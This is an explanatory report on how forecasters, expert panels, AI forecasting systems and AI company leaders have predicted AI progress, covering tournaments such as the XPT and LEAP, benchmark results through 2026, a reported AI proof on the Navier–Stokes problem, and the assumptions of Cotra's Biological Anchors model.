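On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. He later compared them with Hypermind's and with those of Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' predictions. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) gives the actual results as 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

Steinhardt did well this time, with both results near the middle of his distributions, MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th. Metaculus users had forecast slightly higher scores, and he judged that they had done slightly better than him. Hypermind's contestants got MATH about right but missed badly on MMLU. In July Steinhardt had pointed out that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the methods of two existing models should already give about 74%. They had another four weeks to revise, but the actual result of 86.4% still fell far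 outside their final distribution.

He thinks experts improved partly because they made more effort. In 2022 he judged his colleagues by what they said in hallways, while in 2023 he looked at formal predictions that people had some incentive to get right. Minerva surely helped too, since anyone who forecast in July 2022 had just seen a score jump from 7% to 50%, a strong reason to stop assuming slow progress. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer could have drawn the same lesson but apparently did not.

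Steinhardt's success is slim evidence, as he acknowledges, because it consists of only two forecasts. They may even count as one, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics set the MATH record. Anyone who expected a much better language model within the year was likely to do well on both. But Steinhardt also published his reasoning in advance, and it held up reasonably well. He correctly expected larger models to drive the gains on MMLU, but for MATH he forgot that new models would also train on more data.

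### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second, much larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. By the institute's count, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and ranged from possible events within three years to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

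The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about such risks could change one another's minds. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before each submitted new forecasts.

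The institute could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it also paid bonuses for explanations that others found persuasive and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. It was testing whether either skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts.

According to the institute's announcement of the first results, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

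Participants who commented on the announcement blamed practical obstacles. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that written comment threads could resolve such complicated disagreements. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

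The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore reflect a shared social circle.

On at least one AI question, discussion brought the two groups closer together. The experts' initial forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters'. After the debate, the experts lowered theirs considerably and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly, and both groups ended between roughly $100 million and $180 million. Cotra and Piper thought this was far too low and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. If they were right, the debate made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

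### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

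Both groups badly underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they assigned to four outcomes: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI achieved the gold-medal performance in July 2025.

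Brier scores show how costly these forecasts were. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, which scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. The experts' 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The same calculation for the benchmarks treats each outcome as the event that AI would score at least as high as it did:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
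|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

For the three benchmarks, a Brier score of 0.25 is a fairer standard than a perfect zero, because nobody knew beforehand which score would become the threshold. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given AI a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and so would have scored 0.25. The experts' average was more than twice that, and the superforecasters' was more than three times that.

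Experts led superforecasters on AI but tied with them overall because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. The experts' average lead of 0.24 on those four comes to about 0.025 per question across all 38, so superforecasters had to do only slightly better on the other 34 to draw level.

Some of that advantage was in climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The two fields had different experts,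 but given this pattern, it is unclear how much of the AI experts' lead came from knowing more about AI and how much from the optimism that specialists often have about their own field.

Lack of effort is a less plausible explanation for these errors than for those in the researcher surveys, because XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, had money at stake and could read one another's arguments. Metaculus users did not foresee the Olympiad result either. After Minerva appeared, they moved their forecast for a gold medal from about ten years away to seven, or roughly 2029.

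### Why past rates of change misled

Superforecasters usually start with how often something has happened, or how fast a quantity has been changing, and adjust from there. This was sensible for most of the 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The institute tested two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not beat either.

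The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not outperform the rule that extended the trend.

When Steinhardt's contest opened, the MATH benchmark was a few months old and only a couple of models had published scores, all of them low. This short record was a misleading guide to future progress. One reader of his 2022 review suggested looking instead at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, AI went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from that example would have given a similar jump on MATH a much higher probability than one who started from MATH's own scores.

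The reader also expected mathematics scores to move in jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at basic algebra can suddenly solve many new problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the answer. The model then solves the problem with probability q¹⁰, which is 11% when q is 0.8, 35% when q is 0.9, and 60% when q is 0.95. As the individual steps steadily improve, the score rises slowly at first and then very fast, so the early rate of progress is a poor guide to the later one.

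The resources used to achieve the scores were also growing quickly, and XPT participants expected much slower growth. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending would grow 2.3-fold at 11% a year and about tenfold at 34%. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did. Epoch's estimates could be wrong, but anyone who expected resources to grow so slowly had good reason to expect modest scores.

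In one case, however, extrapolating recent progress would have improved the forecasts. The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 put the 95th percentile at 55%, barely above what Minerva scored in mid-2022. Minerva had come out around the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks many superforecasters had not heard of it or had run out of time. They later raised their forecasts, but extending the most recent year's gains would have given a higher and more accurate forecast. They seem to have treated the jump as an exception to a slow trend, but fast progress continued after it.

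### Four questions, one advance

Better language models produced all four AI outcomes, so the four forecasting failures are related. A model that reasons more reliably will score higher on competition problems, exams and questions about long texts.

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their separate probabilities. For the superforecasters, this is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts, it is about 1 in 500. If instead any AI good enough to win Olympiad gold was sure to reach the three benchmark scores as well, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

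The comparison between the two groups depends just as much on whether the four questions were independent. If they were, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. If one advance drove all four results, the ratio is less than four. The true ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure. The experts did better, but much of their lead may come from having been less wrong about one thing, how fast language models would improve.

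The two tournaments were also not independent. One XPT participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters and experts still underestimated progress, even though they had this evidence.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

So far, accuracy on the early questions hasn't shown whose estimates of extinction risk to believe, though the institute had hoped it would. Across participants, the correlations between accuracy about the years to 2025 and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

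This does not show that the two sides are equally likely to be right about 2100. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the two sides mostly gave such similar answers to the near-term questions that the outcomes could not favour one side. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

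More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will be some evidence of which group better judged the pace of AI. It may be much weaker evidence about extinction, because the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent about what would happen by 2030.

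## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 by panels, forecasters and company leaders

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict how far AI would get by the end of the year. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the results.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed AI and chose to take part. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Their review found that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than the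 2047 date AI researchers gave in 2023.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
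| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had already passed their end-of-2025 figure by the end of 2024. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* shows that later respondents were generally more bullish. The accurate 40% forecast therefore owed much to a single score reported by OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

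Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that some people did not extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Respondents overestimated the SWE-Bench Verified score, which is harder to explain because their reasons seem sound even in hindsight.

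The good results probably count as fewer than five independent successes, because scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. They also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate.

The same people were less accurate on revenue than on benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

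Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

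### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started a panel in June 2025 that avoids many weaknesses of earlier surveys. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions.

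The panel, known as LEAP, receives a new set of questions each month. Each question comes with background data and a rule for resolving it, and participants usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Rewards depend on accuracy. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. The organisers weight the experts' answers to match the age, experience, effective altruism affiliation and several other characteristics of the people they originally set out to invite, but this hardly changes the results.

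Despite all this, the panel's forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue have been much too low:

| Question | Asked | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Summer 2025 | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | November to December 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
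| 80% time horizon, the length of software task AI completes four times in five | April to May 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Before July 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast failed fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, because GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030 just after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The question also asks for the best score by any model, so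 lucky runs push the result up. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

By May, the time-horizon forecast was close to failing, with more than seven months left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that participants saw a starting value of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a figure twice as high for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That figure already exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours.

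The FrontierMath forecasts are the most surprising, because the AI Digest's respondents had forecast the same benchmark so well. At the start of 2025 they expected a score of 40% by the end of the year. In summer 2025 Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the LEAP panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. So a group of newsletter readers beat a panel of prominent experts who had about half a year more information. This evidence alone doesn't show that the readers had better judgment, because they had volunteered out of interest in AI, most expected it to advance quickly, and it did in 2025.

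One of LEAP's misses may come from the background data it gave participants. The organisers asked what share of working hours in the United States generative AI would assist, and told participants that the starting level was 2%. The source later revised that estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. They had expected use to double from the level they were shown, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised level. If the figures are comparable, the panel's forecast was too low even though it overestimated growth. Everyone on the panel saw the same starting number, so they may all have made the same error.

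The wording of another question has caused a dispute. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. The organisers had asked the experts to predict which scenario the panel would say, in 2030, had best matched events. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that this differs from asking how likely each scenario is. Someone who expects rapid progress but expects the other panellists to deny it should give the rapid scenario a low number. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but said the main findings stood.

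### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In three of his own formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his interval, and two were far too low.

Grading these forecasts in October 2026 favours the verdict that they were too low, because a forecast for the end of 2026 or for 2030 could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Alexander's 2023 grading of the researcher survey had the same bias. This matters less here because the misses are so large. AI passed the panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 in little more than a year.

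Todd explains his errors by saying that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

The other explanation concerns the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. If the curve is logistic, the standard S-shape, steady progress means that the logarithm of the odds,

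ln[p / (1 − p)],

rises by the same amount each year, where p is the score. Moving from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 on this scale, and moving from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. Moving from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may think of it as two points a year, but the same step would take a score of 50% to 67%.

This mistake can't explain all of the FrontierMath error. The best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, a gain of 0.78 in log-odds. Another year at that pace would have brought it to about 60% at the end of 2026. Instead, the best score reached 94% by September, a log-odds gain of 3.1 in nine months. Even a forecaster who knew the 2025 result and read the curve correctly would have guessed far too low unless they also expected progress to accelerate. Todd admits he gave too little weight to that possibility.

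Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. The GDP and employment figures fit that description, but the revenue figures don't. Correctly predicting little change shows less skill than correctly predicting a large change, since someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted little change.

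In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's participants rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than experts do. For example, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

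### The Navier–Stokes problem

The most striking failure was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% in both groups. For 2040 the median expert said 60%, though a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

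The rule for counting a problem as solved affects what those numbers mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute agrees, which cannot happen until two years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave that a 2% chance, and gave 40% for 2030.

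If the rest of the panel had the two-year rule in mind, 20% by the end of 2030 meant a 20% chance that a solution would appear by the end of 2028, or about 7% a year if spread evenly. The following summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a similar estimate, putting the chance of AI solving one of the problems in 2026 at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). They presumably meant that a proof would appear, since the rule made official recognition in 2026 practically impossible.

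AI solved one within months. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth description breaks down, in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

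The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new model to work on all six that remained. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. In the solution they found, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks. The computing cost millions of dollars.

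OpenAI's own researchers were surprised, and one of them, Noam Brown, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The model had been in training only since late August, so nobody forecasting in early summer could have tested it. That makes the 5% easier to excuse, but it also suggests that forecasters should have focused less on the models they could use and more on what companies might build by the end of the year.

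Some people did have private information that would have been a good reason to forecast above 5%. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its public release, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

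Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having a new idea. Mayland came closer because he took seriously a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland called this the biggest influence on his own forecast and was surprised that others had not given it more weight. The solution came from a different company, about 20 months after Hassabis made his forecast.

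Many forecasters who were wrong about the mathematics will now score well because of the two-year rule. The Clay institute cannot recognise the September proof before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% would then earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and so would a 2% forecast from someone who thought AI was decades away from such a proof.

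### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026 AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best human forecasters on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and other events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' objections that relying on the 2024 forecasts and including many data-heavy questions favours the AI systems.

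Contests with current human forecasts support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of those systems.

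AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. AI forecasters probably underestimate progress because, like superforecasters, they start from past rates of change. When human and AI forecasters both give an event a 5% chance, their agreement adds little evidence, because both may have started from the same period of slower change.

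### Bad luck or bad method

Alexander reports that some experts see no problem, since even good forecasters sometimes miss. A hypothetical case supports this view. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster thought the old trend and the new one equally likely. A benchmark would reach 30% on one trend and 70% on the other, so she forecast 50%. She would miss by 20 points either way, although her reasoning was sound. Because the pace of AI affects nearly every question about it, she would have missed those questions in the same direction. A long list of low forecasts from 2025 and 2026 might therefore result from a single reasonable estimate of the pace of AI that turned out too low.

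But a forecaster in that position should at least have given wide intervals that included the result. She should also learn from repeated losses. Imagine that she starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses. On the first, fast progress will continue. On the second, each year has a 50% chance of bringing a slowdown. After three fast years the second hypothesis has predicted what happened with a probability of only 1/8, and her confidence in the first should have risen from 50% to

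1 / (1 + 1/8) ≈ 89%.

Forecasts halfway between the two trends are reasonable in the first year but hard to defend by the fourth. Forecasts by Steinhardt's contestants were far too low on language benchmarks in 2022, those by participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were too low on scores and events up to 2025, and the LEAP panel's were too low after that.

The forecasting errors look at least partly avoidable. Metaculus users slightly overestimated benchmark scores for 2023, and the AI Digest's respondents came close for 2025, although Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Both groups had recently seen a jump in scores and assumed that more would follow. Todd says that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

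### Company leaders

By contrast, the leaders of AI companies have tended to overestimate progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (March 2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks the prediction as failed. So does *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks well-known claims about AI.

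In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, Anthropic stated that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That was 18 months after the prediction, which had given a timeline of six months. Most software companies don't build AI models, so Anthropic's share is weak evidence about code in general. AI can also write a large share of the code without a large gain in output. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

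Amodei's prediction failed when judged by its deadline. If a late result earns partial credit and Anthropic is the relevant company, the change took three times as long as he predicted. The LEAP experts were wrong by a factor of about five in the other direction, because they expected AI to need more than five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath and it needed little more than one. Todd uses the more lenient scoring. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. Amodei's prediction just fits that rule, though only for Anthropic, and Hassabis's remark about mathematics fits comfortably.

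By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Besides Amodei's, the failures were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and an old prediction about radiologists by the researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Intelligibberish notes that Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. Anyone who repeats a prediction every year will be right if the event ever happens, so a fair record has to include the earlier failures.

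One in five is a low score, but AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a much better record. Of its 69 predictions for the coming year, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Neither record measures calibration, because the predictions don't include probabilities. Many remarks by company leaders can't be scored even in this rough way. For example, Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars are coming "pretty soon", which sets no deadline.

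Company leaders know things that other forecasters don't. They see unreleased models, know what their companies plan to spend and can partly make their own predictions come true, as when Anthropic's engineers hand more of their coding to Claude. They also have reasons to exaggerate, because the promise of rapid progress attracts investors and staff. Inside knowledge does not guarantee accurate forecasts, even about their own business. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, although OpenAI and Anthropic together had by then exceeded what superforecasters expected.

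The AI company leaders' most important predictions are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders of the main companies as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Applying Todd's rule from 2025 would move those dates to 2037 at the latest. But the rule is based on a few claims about the next year or two, and there is no evidence yet that it holds for longer periods or for a goal as loosely defined as human-level AI. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert, assuming that AGI arrives this century, expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that it exists.

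## The Biological Anchors model and its estimate of algorithmic progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the Biological Anchors model to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Its median estimate was about 2050. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. He thinks its date was about twenty years too late, mainly because of its estimate of algorithmic progress.

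Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that output doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. To get a date she could calculate, she asked when a company could afford the computation to train a single AI model with that effect. Such a model would be roughly as capable as a person, though it could be worse at some things and better at others.

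The calculation first estimates how much computation the training would have taken with the methods of 2020. It then estimates how quickly companies would become able to afford that training as they spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms needed less computation. The forecast date is the first year in which they could afford it.

### How much computation training would take

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), a long interview with Cotra, outlines the argument. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, does the equivalent of one to ten arithmetic operations when it fires, and it fires about once a second. More complicated things may happen inside neurons, but synapses outnumber neurons about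 a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do a thousand times as much work as a synapse to matter. The total comes to about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Carlsmith asked experts where the brain might be doing further computation, and thought most of the possibilities were not very plausible. His estimate could still be wrong by a factor of roughly 100.

Cotra then adjusted this estimate by judgment. Engineered products tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A camera, for example, records less detail than an eye and takes more energy to make. This was a reason to assume a model larger than the brain, but the model would not have to do everything a brain does. She settled on ten times the brain's computation.

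The amount of training was harder to estimate. Cotra used six possible answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists them:

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain growing up, from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Current training methods, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
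| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes, hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks, months or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% is for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

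The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher because machines have always needed more practice than people to learn a task. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode worm.

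The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They estimate the training computation as

C = F × H × D,

where F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, D is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, and H is the "effective horizon length", the seconds of experience behind each piece. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game to find out whether it won. Nobody had measured what H would be for a transformative model, and Cotra's range ran from one second to 10⁹ seconds.

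Larger models also need more feedback, so D rises roughly in proportion to F. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore changes C by a factor of about a hundred. Cotra told Filan that this estimate was the most important number in the Biological Anchors model, because it affects every anchor.

She called the weights "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". She checked them by weighting all six anchors equally, then by using only the three neural network anchors, and the median hardly moved. This is reassuring about the weights, but the check could not have exposed an error in Carlsmith's estimate, because such an error would have shifted all the anchors in the same direction.

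Cotra also assigned less probability to the lowest training costs, because she thought that if a million dollars were enough to train transformative AI, somebody would already have done it. She was undecided about whether the same was true of $30 billion. She estimated that without this reasoning, and without her expectation that progress would be fairly gradual, the forecast would have been at least five and perhaps ten years earlier. Her general view about markets therefore affected the date about as much as many of the technical inputs did.

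### When companies could afford it

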